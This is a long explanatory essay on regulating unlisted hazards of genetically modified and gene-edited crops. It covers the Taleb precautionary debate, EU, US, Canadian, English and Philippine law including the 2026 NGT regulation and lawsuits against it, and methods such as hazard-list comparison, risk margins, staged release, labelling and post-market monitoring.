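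Seed companies are the most plausible route to irreversible global harm, because they can put one trait into most of a staple crop within a few years. Tagliabue replies that breeders cross each modified trait into tens or hundreds of local varieties, so the crop remains diverse. This diversity protects the crop against a weakness in one variety, but not in the trait itself. The American maize losses of 1970 came from a trait shared across varieties, Texas cytoplasm, but they fell far short of irreversible global harm.

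The paper uses the nineteenth-century potato famine as its example, and critics pointed out that genetic engineering did not exist then. Taleb and colleagues reply that planting a single crop over large areas is a separate danger, that modified crops make it worse, and that farmers should move to more diverse alternatives in any case. Diversifying is good advice, but it applies equally to a conventional variety that is planted too widely.

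#### Damage to ecosystems

The authors describe ecosystems as fragile, which means harm grows faster than its cause. A person who falls 10 metres suffers far more than ten times the injury of a 1-metre fall. A coffee cup can survive thousands of small earthquakes but break in a large one. Novella accepts the idea but thinks it weakens their case. He says each new crop is like a fall of one foot, and a hundred small falls don't add up to a fatal one. He considers invasive species far riskier than modified crops, and although they can devastate an ecosystem, a new balance eventually forms.

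Neither side has measured how large a disturbance modified crops would cause. Small disturbances can add up if the system does not recover between them, or if they all weaken the same thing, such as the insects that pollinate crops. Novella's example of invasive species is still strong evidence against total collapse, because people have moved thousands of species around the world and the damage, though often severe and permanent, has been far less than that.

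#### Damage to health

By 2014, about 90 percent of the maize and 94 percent of the soybeans grown in America were genetically modified. Taleb and colleagues note that companies do not test such foods on people before selling them. Tagliabue replies that syrup, oil and starch from modified maize are indistinguishable from those from ordinary maize.

A small risk to each person could cause many deaths if enough people ate a modified food. To cause ruin, however, the food would have to kill or sterilise nearly everyone, including people who never ate it, before anyone noticed. According to excerpts in Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs*, the risk writer David Ropeik observed that none of the studies the authors cite points to anything like this. The authors could reply that they need no evidence of harm, but they would still need some reason to put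 a slow or moderate illness in the same class as extinction.

### Is conventional breeding gradual and local?

Taleb and colleagues think breeding works from the bottom up, while genetic engineering works from the top down. Farmers try a slightly different plant in one place and stop growing it if it is bad. Engineers design a change and introduce it widely, and they can make changes that breeding could not, such as moving a fish gene into a tomato. Taleb and colleagues also compare modified crops to diseases that jump from animals to people, which are often especially deadly because the germ has not evolved alongside its new host.

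This describes traditional farming fairly well but mutation breeding much less well. Tagliabue compares Clearfield maize, a mutation-bred crop that tolerates one weedkiller, with Roundup Ready maize, which is genetically engineered to tolerate another. By the authors' reasoning, he says, people should put a safety cordon around a field of Roundup Ready maize and play in a field of Clearfield maize. Daily Maverick adds that farmers would discard a harmful modified plant just as they would a harmful conventional one.

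The reply to Charles cites the National Academies' 2004 report, which ranked 12 ways of changing a plant by how likely they were to have unintended effects. Three of the four riskiest methods were forms of genetic engineering, including both methods of transferring genes from distantly related species. This supports the reply's argument about fish genes in tomatoes. But mutation breeding ranked as the riskiest method, and one way of transferring genes from a close relative ranked as safer than an ordinary cross between related species.

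The authors replied that the ranking covers genetic effects, while they are more concerned about whole organisms and ecosystems. They also argued that mutations mostly resemble natural ones, and that a plant with too many of them will probably fail to grow before it can do harm. This is plausible, but it is the type of biological argument they had compared to carpentry.

The reply to Charles and the project page define modified organisms differently. The reply covers any organism that people have changed "in a targeted way", which would include a gene-edited crop with one of its own genes switched off. The project page covers only transgenic organisms, which carry transferred genes. A government that wanted to follow their advice would need to know which definition to use.

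### Their answer on famine and golden rice

Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that modified crops are needed to prevent hunger. They call it "a deceitful strategy", no different from urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They say hunger comes from bad economic and agricultural policies. The United States was turning more than 40 percent of its maize into ethanol, and they estimate that this maize could have fed about two-thirds of a billion people.

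They point to alternatives to golden rice, such as adding vitamins to ordinary food, and argue that an error with the rice could do far more harm than an equal success could do good. They also question the motives of companies that promote it. Daily Maverick replies that foundations and public institutes developed the rice, and that the companies allowed free use of their patents.

A government should compare golden rice with other ways of supplying vitamin A, and the fall in deficiency in the Philippines shows that other ways can work. But it could adopt other policies, such as reducing ethanol production, and approve the rice as well. The comparison with Russian roulette is unfair, because everybody knows that the revolver contains a bullet, whereas the two sides disagree about whether golden rice could cause global ruin. Someone who thinks it could not would decide the case by the ordinary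 comparison of children's lives with unlisted hazards.

### Risks that people share

Gelman (2015) takes a position between Taleb and the biologists. He is wary of phrases such as "burden of proof" and "scientific near-certainty" because they tend to lead people to count the risks on only one side of a decision. But he agrees that people should treat risks that could strike everyone together, such as asteroid impacts and world wars, differently from risks that strike individuals separately, such as car crashes. He adds that this distinction does not settle what the policy on modified crops should be.

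Risks with the same expected number of deaths can differ in whether humanity could recover from them. Suppose each of eight billion people has a one in a million chance of dying from some cause each year. If the deaths are independent, about 8,000 people die every year and humanity continues. If the risk is perfectly shared, each year there is a one in a million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 a year in both cases, so an assessor who looks only at that average would treat them as equal.

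The argument for a general ban fails because it treats every modified crop as equally dangerous, when most have no plausible way to cause global ruin. But it does give assessors a reason to ask whether any harm from a particular crop could spread and persist before they estimate how likely a harm is. They can check whether the plant could survive outside a field or cross with wild relatives, how much of the food supply would share the new trait and how soon, and whether farmers could go back to the old variety within a season.

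Assessors can answer these questions without knowing what the harm would be. Suppose a region relies on four staple crops, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. All four will fail together about once in 100 million years. If they share a trait that could make them all fail together, with a one in 10,000 chance each year, total failure becomes about 10,000 times as likely. The calculation is the same whether the trait came from a laboratory or a conventional breeder, and whether the cause of the failure is a fungus, an insect or something nobody has thought of.

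## How have laws and courts dealt with harms that cannot be tested for?

An assessor can ask how far a crop might spread only if the law requires someone to assess that crop, so every government that regulates new crops has to decide which ones need checking. This decision matters most for unlisted hazards, because a breeder may find a known toxin in an exempt plant by measuring it out of habit, but nobody searches the plant for a hazard that no one has named.

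### Checking the method or the plant

Under a method-based law, whether a plant needs approval depends on how developers made it, so anyone who inserts a gene has to apply, whatever the gene does. Under a product-based law, approval depends on the plant's characteristics. Canada, the usual example of a product-based system, reviews plants with novel traits whichever method produced them. In the 1990s its regulators therefore assessed both transgenic rapeseed and a weedkiller-tolerant rapeseed that breeders had made with a mutation-causing chemical.

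A method-based law has an advantage over a product-based one with unlisted hazards, because it applies even when nobody has noticed anything odd about the plant. The breeders of the Lenape potato, for example, thought it was good for making crisps. Under a product-based law, its high level of natural poison could have triggered a review only if someone had measured it first. But a purely method-based law would not have required a review of Lenape either, because its breeders used conventional crossing.

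Few countries use a pure version of either system. The United States describes its system as product-based, yet for decades its Department of Agriculture chose which plants to review largely by whether developers had used DNA from a plant pest, such as the soil bacterium that carries genes into plant cells. In 2016 the department told a researcher at Pennsylvania State University that it would not regulate a mushroom he had edited to brown more slowly, because the mushroom contained no such DNA. In 2020 the department issued a rule exempting plants with certain changes that conventional breeders could also have made. A federal court struck down the rule in December 2024, partly because the department had not adequately justified the exemptions.

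### Europe's original rules

The European Union regulates genetically modified organisms (GMOs) according to how they are made. Directive 2001/18 defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Developers must assess the environmental risks and obtain consent before they release one. Regulation 1829/2003 added a separate approval for genetically modified food and animal feed, based on an assessment by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

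This definition covers plants bred with radiation or chemicals, but the directive exempts them because, according to its preamble, these breeding methods have a long safety record. Lawmakers thus used a method's record as evidence about every plant it would later produce, including varieties with no record of their own.

The directive also requires a company that sells a modified crop to have a monitoring plan. One of the plan's required purposes is to find harmful effects that the risk assessment did not anticipate.

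### The trade dispute of 2006

From 1999 to 2003, the European Union in practice stopped approving new genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and a panel ruled on the dispute in 2006.

Under WTO rules, a government that restricts a food to protect health must normally base the restriction on a risk assessment. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, the government may instead act provisionally on the information it has, but it must look for more and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

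The panel found that the European Union had caused undue delay, through the general halt and in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It also ruled against nine bans that six member states had imposed on crops the Union had already approved. The member states argued that the evidence was insufficient. The panel answered that evidence is insufficient only when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. The Union's own scientific committees had already done such assessments for these crops and found no reason for the bans.

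That interpretation makes it hard to justify a restriction by citing unlisted hazards. Any assessment may have missed something, so if that possibility alone made the evidence insufficient, no amount of evidence would be enough. The panel accepted that a government may respond more cautiously than others to an assessment that itself describes uncertainties. A regulator who can point to a specific gap, such as a missing allergy test, is therefore in a stronger legal position than one who argues only that science is fallible.

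People on both sides have read more into the ruling than it contains. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe, and it did not deny the Union's right to require approval before sale. It also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law.

A European court had made a similar distinction in 2002, when the drug company Pfizer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. Some scientists feared that this use would make bacteria resistant to drugs that people need. The court upheld the ban although nobody had proved the danger. It also held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk without scientific support. By this standard, a government may act on a known unknown, but not merely because an unknown unknown might exist.

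Since 2015, European Union member states have had a way to ban modified crops without showing that the crops could harm anyone. A government can ask for its territory to be left out of a crop's authorisation without giving a reason, and the ban stands if the company does not object. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, has accepted this procedure.

### The 2018 ruling on edited plants

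Genome editing hardly existed when lawmakers wrote the 2001 directive, so it was unclear whether the exemption for mutation breeding covered edited plants. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several other groups challenged in court French rules that exempted plants made with newer mutation techniques. They were particularly concerned about weedkiller-tolerant varieties.

On 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that organisms made by mutation techniques are GMOs, and that the exemption covers only techniques with a long safety record. Techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 did not qualify. The judges reasoned that the risks of the new techniques might be similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that developers could use them to produce new varieties much faster and in greater numbers.

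The argument about speed has merit, because a technique that lets breeders release ten times as many varieties should lead to about ten times as many surprises, even if each variety is as safe as before. This is a reason to be careful about any fast method of breeding. It is not evidence that an individual edited plant is more dangerous than a conventional one, and the court made no such finding.

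After the ruling, a plant with a mutation caused by radiation was exempt, but a plant with the same mutation made with CRISPR needed full approval. The European Commission studied the problem at the request of the member states and proposed new rules in 2023.

### The new European categories

The European Parliament and Council adopted the new law, the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (Regulation 2026/1388), on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GMO rules.

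The regulation covers plants made by changing DNA at chosen places or by adding DNA from the breeders' gene pool. That pool consists of the species itself and any others it can be crossed with, even if the cross needs advanced laboratory techniques. Plants with genes from outside the pool stay under the old rules.

A plant belongs to the first category, NGT-1, if its changes stay within these limits:

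| Type of change | Limit |
|---|---|
| Replacing or inserting DNA letters at a chosen place | 20 letters per change |
| Deleting DNA at a chosen place | Any length |
| Changes of the two kinds above in one protein-coding sequence | Three |
| Adding or swapping in a continuous stretch from the gene pool | Any length, if it interrupts none of the plant's genes or if the resulting combination already occurs in the pool |
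| Reversing or moving a continuous stretch of the plant's own DNA | The same condition |
| All changes together | 20 for each set of chromosomes |

The last limit depends on how many sets of chromosomes the plant has. A plant with two sets could apparently have 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, could have 120.

A plant cannot be NGT-1, however small the change, if its developers intended it to tolerate herbicides or to produce a "known insecticidal substance". Herbicide tolerance can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying, and an insecticide in a plant may kill pollinators as well as pests. Both exclusions depend on somebody having recognised the trait. If an edit accidentally caused a plant to make an unfamiliar compound that killed bees, neither exclusion would apply.

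To obtain NGT-1 status, a developer submits the DNA sequence, a description of the new traits and evidence linking the changes to those traits. National authorities or EFSA then have 30 working days to check whether the plant meets the criteria. According to the preamble, this check "does not involve any risk assessment". The developer does not have to provide a rat study or compare the plant's composition with that of conventional varieties.

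NGT-1 plants are still subject to the laws that apply to ordinary crops. Authorities can withdraw a dangerous food in an emergency. If a plant's composition differs enough to affect its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, the food counts as a novel food and needs a risk assessment. This rule could require an assessment of an edited potato with twice the usual level of natural poison, but only if somebody measured the poison. Seed must have an NGT-1 label, but food made from the crop need not.

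Every other plant covered by the regulation is in the second category, NGT-2. Developers still need approval, and they must always describe the plant and its altered DNA. But they must supply toxicity, allergy and composition data only where needed to address a "risk hypothesis", meaning a stated idea of how the plant might do harm. This avoids pointless tests, but it also means the tests will mostly cover hazards that someone has already listed. Authorities can also waive post-sale environmental monitoring if they have good grounds.

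The table compares how the rules treat four kinds of crop.

| Crop | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize with a bacterial gene | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Risk assessment, because the trait is novel |
| Edited crop with one gene switched off | Risk assessment | Usually only a DNA check | Risk assessment if the result is novel |
| Edited weedkiller-tolerant crop | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Risk assessment if the trait is novel |
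| Mutation-bred weedkiller-tolerant crop | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt from GMO rules | Risk assessment if the trait is novel |

The reform still regulates partly by method, although *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026), a summary by the British trade body Fresh Produce Consortium, describes it as a move from regulating the method to regulating the final plant. A developer needs the DNA check only because of the method used, since a breeder who obtained the same plant with radiation would not need it. The oddest result, shown in the last two rows, is that the regulation covers only edited weedkiller-tolerant crops, even though its preamble accepts that such crops can cause resistant weeds whatever the breeding technique.

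### Does "could have been bred" mean safe?

The main argument for NGT-1 is that plants which could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding have comparable risks. This argument is very strong when the edited plant's DNA exactly matches that of an existing plant. If a developer edited wheat to match a variety that people have eaten for 50 years, it would be strange to fear the new plant more than the old one, since the same DNA makes the same proteins however it came about.

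The preamble also cites a 2023 report by European GMO laboratories, which found that no analytical method can distinguish plants with identical DNA sequences. Inspectors would therefore struggle to enforce a rule that treats such plants differently, especially when the plants come from countries that keep no records of editing.

But an NGT-1 plant's changes only have to be of a type and size that breeding can produce, so the plant does not have to match any existing variety. A developer could insert any of the roughly one trillion possible sequences of 20 DNA letters. Small changes can also have large effects. In people, one altered letter in the gene for haemoglobin causes sickle cell disease, and in several crops, changing a single letter is enough to give tolerance to a weedkiller.

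Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of modified crops, made a related objection to the 2023 proposal. It argued that some of the plants that would qualify could in theory arise through breeding, but are so unlikely that breeders would have to wait billions of years for them.

Low-gluten wheat, which the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives as an example of what the techniques can produce, shows how this could happen. In 2018 Susana Sánchez-León and colleagues reported that they had used CRISPR to alter up to 35 of the 45 genes they had identified for one group of gluten proteins in a single wheat line. Suppose radiation has a one in 10,000 chance of disabling any one of those genes in a seedling. The chance that it disables a particular 35 in the same seedling is

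(1/10,000)³⁵ = 1 in 10¹⁴⁰

A breeder could instead find the mutations one at a time and combine them by crossing, which is far more feasible but would still take a huge amount of work. Yet altering both copies of all 35 genes would make 70 changes, which is below the apparent limit of 120 for bread wheat.

The calculation shows that editing can produce plants that breeders would practically never have made, but not that those plants are dangerous. Ordinary crosses also create combinations of genes that have never existed before, often thousands at once. To show that edited plants deserve more scrutiny, critics need a reason to think that many deliberate changes to related genes are more likely to cause trouble than the random mixture in a cross. One plausible reason is that plants often have several copies of a gene, so that if one stops working, another can do its job. Editing can disable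 all the copies at once. But in low-gluten wheat, disabling them is the purpose, and a developer would know to look at the proteins affected.

Testbiotech's *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026) calls the limit of 20 changes arbitrary, and cites estimates that more than 90 percent of NGT plants could reach the market without a mandatory environmental risk assessment. The limit is arbitrary in the way that speed limits and many other legal limits are, since nothing suddenly becomes dangerous at the 21st change. The more serious problem is that the number of changes is a poor guide to their effects. GGSC (2026), a legal opinion published by a German organic trade body before the law was adopted, pointed out that a developer can have a plant classified as NGT-1 without showing that it poses no risk.

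Evidence from conventional breeding can show at most that edited plants are about as safe as conventional ones. That is still reassuring, because failures like the Lenape potato are rare. An edited plant with one or two familiar changes probably warrants as much confidence as a new conventional variety. The comparison is less reassuring for a plant with dozens of changes that have never occurred together.

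### The lawsuits against the new rules

Some member states opposed the regulation from the start. When the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, adopted its position in April 2026, Slovakia, Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania and Slovenia voted against it. Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained.

On 2 September 2026 the Slovak government approved legal action. *PM Fico*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR, quotes Prime Minister Robert Fico as objecting that there was no evidence for assurances of safety and that "we don't know what it could do". However, the country's academy of sciences had publicly supported the regulation, according to *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation*, a press release from ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of the reform.

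GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported on 23 September that the EU's judicial portal had published two cases. Slovakia is suing the European Parliament and the Council before the Court of Justice (C-1034/26). Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, a German organic plant-breeding association, and other applicants have brought a case before the General Court (T-622/26). Filing such a case does not suspend a regulation, so the new rules will still apply from July 2028 unless the judges decide otherwise.

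Fico's remark about not knowing is true of every new variety, including conventional ones. His agriculture ministry had earlier made a more precise argument, according to European Newsroom. It said that because the techniques and their products are new, the precautionary principle requires a scientific evaluation of each NGT-1 plant's effects on health and the environment. The principle is in the EU treaties, and lawmakers have to respect it.

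That argument would extend the principle beyond the Pfizer case, in which the court decided that lawmakers may act before anyone has proved a danger. Slovakia needs the judges to decide that lawmakers must require an assessment even when they have concluded that the risks are comparable to those of ordinary breeding. European courts usually give lawmakers wide discretion on complex scientific questions and look for a manifest error. Slovakia's best chance may therefore be to challenge the specific limits, such as the number of changes allowed, rather than to argue that the plants could have unknown effects.

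SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the lawsuit, describes another argument, that edited plants should be bound by the same rules as other GMOs because the Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that they are GMOs. This argument looks weaker because the court was interpreting the 2001 directive, which lawmakers can change with later legislation. The new regulation also still defines NGT plants as genetically modified, but exempts some of them from the rules. The 2018 ruling would help Slovakia more if the judges decided that its reasoning followed from the treaties and not just from the wording of the directive.

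The German breeders may not get a hearing on the science at all. A member state can always challenge a Union law, but a private applicant usually has to show that the law affects it directly and individually, in a way that sets it apart from everyone else. Courts interpret this test strictly, and the judges could dismiss the case on that ground alone. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* describes what appears to be the same action, brought by a coalition of breeders, farmers and food businesses. One of the coalition's lawyers, Gerd Winter, acknowledged that the high threshold for admissibility was a problem.

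In its published grounds, the coalition disputes the claim that NGT-1 plants are equivalent to conventional ones and objects to the loss of environmental assessments, labels and national cultivation bans. It also argues that farmers and companies who promise food free of genetic modification will have to pay to keep NGT-1 plants out. The grounds include no hazard in any particular plant, and a court could accept the argument about costs even if every NGT-1 plant were harmless to eat.

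### England and the Philippines

England acted before the European Union. Its Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 created a separate category for plants whose altered DNA could have resulted from traditional breeding or natural processes. In 2026 the English High Court ruled on the regulations made under the Act, in a case that concerned advice about labelling and traceability. The judges did not find that precision-bred plants were dangerous, so the ruling is not evidence of harm.

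Philippine courts have gone much further in acting on uncertainty. The country's rules for environmental cases require courts to apply the precautionary principle when there is no full scientific certainty that an activity causes environmental harm, and to give the benefit of the doubt to people's constitutional right to a healthy environment. In 2015 the Supreme Court relied on the principle to stop field trials of Bt eggplant, which contains a bacterial gene for insect resistance. It set the decision aside the following year because the trials had already finished.

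Greenpeace, the farmer-scientist network MASIPAG and other petitioners later challenged the permits for Bt eggplant and golden rice. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits, citing conflicting scientific views about the crops' risks. It ordered commercial growing to stop until the authorities and developers provided proof of safety and showed that they had complied with the law.

The developers can meet this condition only if "proof of safety" means passing stated tests, since nobody can prove that harm is impossible. Stopping Bt eggplant also has risks, because farmers are likely to spray more insecticide, which can harm people and the environment.

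The crops' developers asked the court to reconsider. The ruling did not stop the Philippines from approving modified crops, and the country has since approved a rice enriched with iron and zinc despite MASIPAG's objections.

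## What can be done when the list is known to be incomplete?

No developer can give the Philippine court complete proof of safety. Developers and regulators can still search harder before a release for hazards that nobody has described, limit the damage that a missed hazard could do, and make sure that somebody notices the damage quickly.

### Finding more of the missing hazards

A simple way to lengthen a hazard list is to have two teams write separate lists and compare them only when both have finished. At the London warfarin clinic, each team missed more than half of the risks the other found, so combining the lists added many risks to each. Teams with different training or methods gain the most from combining their lists.

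STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a newer method than HAZOP, also looks for accidents in which no part has failed. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in roughly this way in 1999. Benjamin and colleagues recount that one organisation had written flight software that used metric units, while another was entering thruster data in Imperial units. An engineer who checked either organisation's work on its own might have found nothing wrong. Leveson claims in *STPA Handbook* that the method can identify early some unknown unknowns that engineers used to find only once a system was operating. She developed the method, so a trial in which separate teams applied STPA and HAZOP to the same system would be better evidence.

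In an article for i2Insights, Tyson Browning, who studies project management, suggests 36 places to look for unknown risks. He divides a project into six parts, including its tools, its people and its surroundings, and examines each for six conditions that tend to hide surprises, such as rapid change or vague information. Someone assessing a new maize might combine "surroundings" with "rapid change" and ask what would happen if a new pest arrived. One reader objected that the method detects nothing, since people can examine only the conditions they know about. That is true of hazards nobody could have known, but Browning's research found that people could have discovered many surprises by examining the right things earlier. He also recommends rewarding whoever brings bad news.

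Browning also asks his students which of two similar projects is riskier, one with 100 identified risks or one with none. He says many managers wrongly choose the one with 100. A regulator who treats a long hazard list as a sign of a dangerous product gives companies a reason to list fewer hazards.

Outside critics have a motive to find hazards that a company would prefer to miss, but they need time and money, so a regulator who wants their criticism may have to pay for it. EFSA publishes applications for modified crops and invites public comments. *Assessment of genetically modified soybean MON 87769 for renewal authorisation* (Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues, 2026) reports that EFSA received none on that soybean in 2025, and the same panel's *Assessment of genetically modified maize Bt11 × MIR162 × MIR604 × GA21* (2026) reports none on that maize in 2026. Both were renewals of old approvals,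 which attract less interest than new crops.

Accident records can also reveal hazards missing from the list. Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing unknown risk*, describe a gap between the accidents that chemical companies foresee and the major accidents that happen. One reason is that companies learn poorly from accidents elsewhere. Another is that analysts often choose one worst case to represent a group of similar accidents, which hides the smaller, more likely ones.

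People can systematically invent scenarios for hazards that have no record. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for advanced AI. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, independent insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and the two groups repeat the process. This resembles an American exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove all the ambiguity about harms that nobody has imagined.

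### Leaving a margin

Engineers can also leave a margin for hazards they fail to find. Space programmes routinely keep reserves for cost, schedule and mass. Benjamin and colleagues propose a similar reserve for the calculated probability of an accident, which the programmes' safety policies have not required.

Suppose that unlisted and underappreciated risks together are *k* times as large as the calculated risk. The true risk is then 1 + *k* times the calculated one, so a system meets its safety limit only if

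calculated risk ≤ limit / (1 + *k*)

If *k* is 2, the true risk is three times the calculated risk. To meet a limit of one loss in 500 flights, the calculated risk must therefore be no more than one in 1,500. The table applies the same limit to the values of *k* that Benjamin and colleagues suggest.

| System | *k* | Highest calculated risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 in 500 |
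| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | About 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost | About 2 | 1 in 1,500 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | 1 in 2,500 |
| New technology and extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 | 1 in 5,000 |

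The managers' priorities affect the margin as much as the technology does. This is plausible because hurried people miss things, but the values are rough.

A margin of this kind also has a loophole, because an analyst can meet the stricter requirement by leaving hazards out instead of improving the design. Benjamin and colleagues therefore restrict their values to assessments that cover all the important known sources of risk. Somebody independent has to check that an assessment meets this condition.

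They use a ratio because a good repair often protects against more than the hazard that prompted it. After foam destroyed Columbia, NASA began photographing each Shuttle in orbit so that astronauts could repair any serious damage. The photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But if engineers fix only one narrow fault, the calculated risk falls while the hidden risk stays the same, and the old value of *k* becomes too small.

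Nobody calculates a total risk for a modified maize, so a regulator has nothing to divide by 1 + *k*, and independent barriers are more useful. If a crop can reach people only when three independent barriers fail, and each fails one time in 100, all three fail one time in a million. But if a single event that happens one time in 1,000 disables all three, the chance is about one in 1,000, however good each barrier is. The care of farmers and merchants was almost the only barrier between StarLink maize in the field and taco shells. Routine DNA tests at the mill would have added a second. Such barriers protect people from every harm that eating the crop could cause, including harms that nobody has thought of.

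### Starting small

Suppose a new food harms one in 10,000 of the people who eat it. If a company first sells it to 100,000 people, it harms about ten of them, compared with about 10,000 if the company sells it to 100 million people at once.

A gradual start can also make later uses safer. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of rockets roughly halved every 40 flights as engineers learned from failures. Suppose a new rocket starts with a 10 percent chance of failure and improves at this rate. We would expect about 4.4 failures in 80 successive flights, including 2.9 in the first 40. If the owners launched all 80 rockets on the same day, we would expect eight failures, because engineers could not use lessons from one flight to improve another.

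So learning prevents nearly half of the losses, but the owners have to accept the early losses and wait for the later flights. They can reduce the cost of those early losses by putting cheap cargo on the first rockets. Food regulators have no equivalent of cheap cargo, although they can start with adult volunteers who know the food is new.

Harm from a food can also take much longer to appear than a rocket failure. A food that causes cancer after 20 years would pass a two-year trial in one region. A gradual start reduces the damage from unlisted harms that appear quickly, but it helps with slow harms only if the first stage lasts long enough for them to appear. Delaying wider use of a crop like golden rice for that long could lead to many deaths.

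### What a study of eaters needs

Food Science Central points out that checks before a food goes on sale cannot determine exactly who will eat it, how much they will eat, or whether children, pregnant women or people with allergies will have unexpected reactions. To find out once it is on sale, researchers need to know who ate the food, who did not, and what happened to both groups.

Margarine with added plant sterols, which lower cholesterol, met all these conditions. The tub has a brand name, so people know whether they eat it. NutraIngredients' *Phytosterols/stanols work in real populations, says study* (2006) describes a five-year comparison in which cholesterol stayed level in users and rose in non-users. People who buy such margarine may also exercise more, so the margarine may not explain the whole difference. The researchers measured cholesterol because they expected it to change.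 To discover an unlisted harm, they would have had to look at many other outcomes and deal with false alarms.

Researchers usually can't measure how much modified maize or soya people eat, because merchants mix grain from many farms and factories turn it into ingredients for thousands of products. Hardly anyone in the United States avoids these ingredients completely, and nobody could say from memory how much they ate last year. *A systematic review of supermarket automated electronic sales data* reports that even for ordinary foods, surveys that rely on people's own reports tend to underestimate what they eat. Supermarket records are more objective, but they can't distinguish two bottles of oil that have the same product code.

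A study is much less able to detect harm when researchers have to guess who ate the food. Suppose a food raises the rate of a disease from 1 to 2 percent. If researchers sort everyone correctly, the two groups differ by one percentage point. If only 60 percent of the people classed as eaters really ate the food, and 40 percent of those classed as non-eaters did too, the rates become 1.6 and 1.4 percent. The difference shrinks to 0.2 points, and the study would have to be about 25 times as large to detect it.

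#### Labels as a tool for detection

Labels on modified food can help researchers find harm, although people usually defend them as a matter of choice. The words "genetically modified" are too vague for this purpose. A hidden toxin would probably be in one crop, and a study that combined that crop with 50 harmless ones would dilute the effect, so a useful label would need to identify the modification. European regulators already give each modification a code, such as MON-87769-7 for the soybean that Casacuberta and colleagues assessed.

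The code does not need to be on the front of the packet. Production records allowed investigators of the tryptophan epidemic to trace pills to one manufacturer and then to particular batches. A company could likewise record which modified crops went into each batch of food, and doctors could consult the records if an odd illness appeared. A prominent warning might make detection harder, because health-conscious shoppers would avoid the food, and the people who still ate it would differ from them in many other ways. But a patient who has never seen a label is less likely to suspect the food. Labels and batch records therefore work best together, though keeping grain separate enough for either to be accurate costs money.

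### What monitoring in Europe has delivered

European law requires environmental monitoring of modified crops, but monitoring the people who eat them is optional. According to the European Commission's *About monitoring plans and reports*, regulators may ask for it when they need to check whether people use a food as intended and how much they eat.

Regulators seldom ask for genetically modified food to be monitored after it goes on sale. *Scientific opinion on application EFSA‐GMO‐NL‐2013‐120* explains that one modified soybean did not need monitoring because the plant showed no relevant changes and people would not eat more soya because of it. This is a sensible reason not to measure consumption, but a weaker reason not to look for illness, since an unlisted hazard is one that the earlier tests missed.

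The soybean MON 87769 was an exception because its oil contains fatty acids that ordinary soya oil lacks. The company had to report each year how much of the oil Europe imported for food and, if there was any, who was consuming it. Casacuberta and colleagues found that the reports for 2015 to 2023 recorded no such imports, so there was no consumption to study. Even if there had been imports, the company would have measured consumption, not health. *Assessment of genetically modified oilseed rape 73496 for food and feed uses* recommends the same sequence for another crop, collecting import figures first and surveying diets only if there are imports.

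For most imported crops, companies instead search the scientific literature and collect reports from the trade federations that import and process the grain. NK603, the maize in Séralini's experiment, was the subject of nine such annual reports between 2014 and 2023, according to *Assessment of genetically modified maize NK603 for renewal authorisation*. The federations report harm from handling grain, such as asthma that dockworkers might develop from the dust, but they would not hear of a family that fell ill after eating food made from it.

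*Scientific Opinion on development needs for the allergenicity and protein safety assessment*, a 2022 EFSA review, reports little progress on how to monitor reactions to new foods, although experts identified the gap many years earlier. Among other measures, it suggests adapting the registries in which doctors already record severe allergic reactions. This would be fairly cheap and would also cover conventional foods.

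Farm animals would be easier to study than people because farmers know what their animals eat. The European project MARLON designed a method for such studies, but CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* states that the project was not meant to do any monitoring itself. MARLON's researchers found no reports of allergic reactions to genetically modified feed in livestock, according to *Case studies on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2017). Farmers would probably notice a severe reaction in a herd but could easily miss a mild one.

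#### The maize in Spanish fields

Europe's most thorough monitoring is of MON 810, the insect-resistant maize, which farmers in Spain and Portugal planted on about 70,000 hectares in 2024. *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of unexpected harm. Farmers had completed more than 4,100 questionnaires since 2006, so this finding is good evidence against any common problem that a farmer would see and mention. But the questionnaire has few questions about wildlife or habitats around the field.

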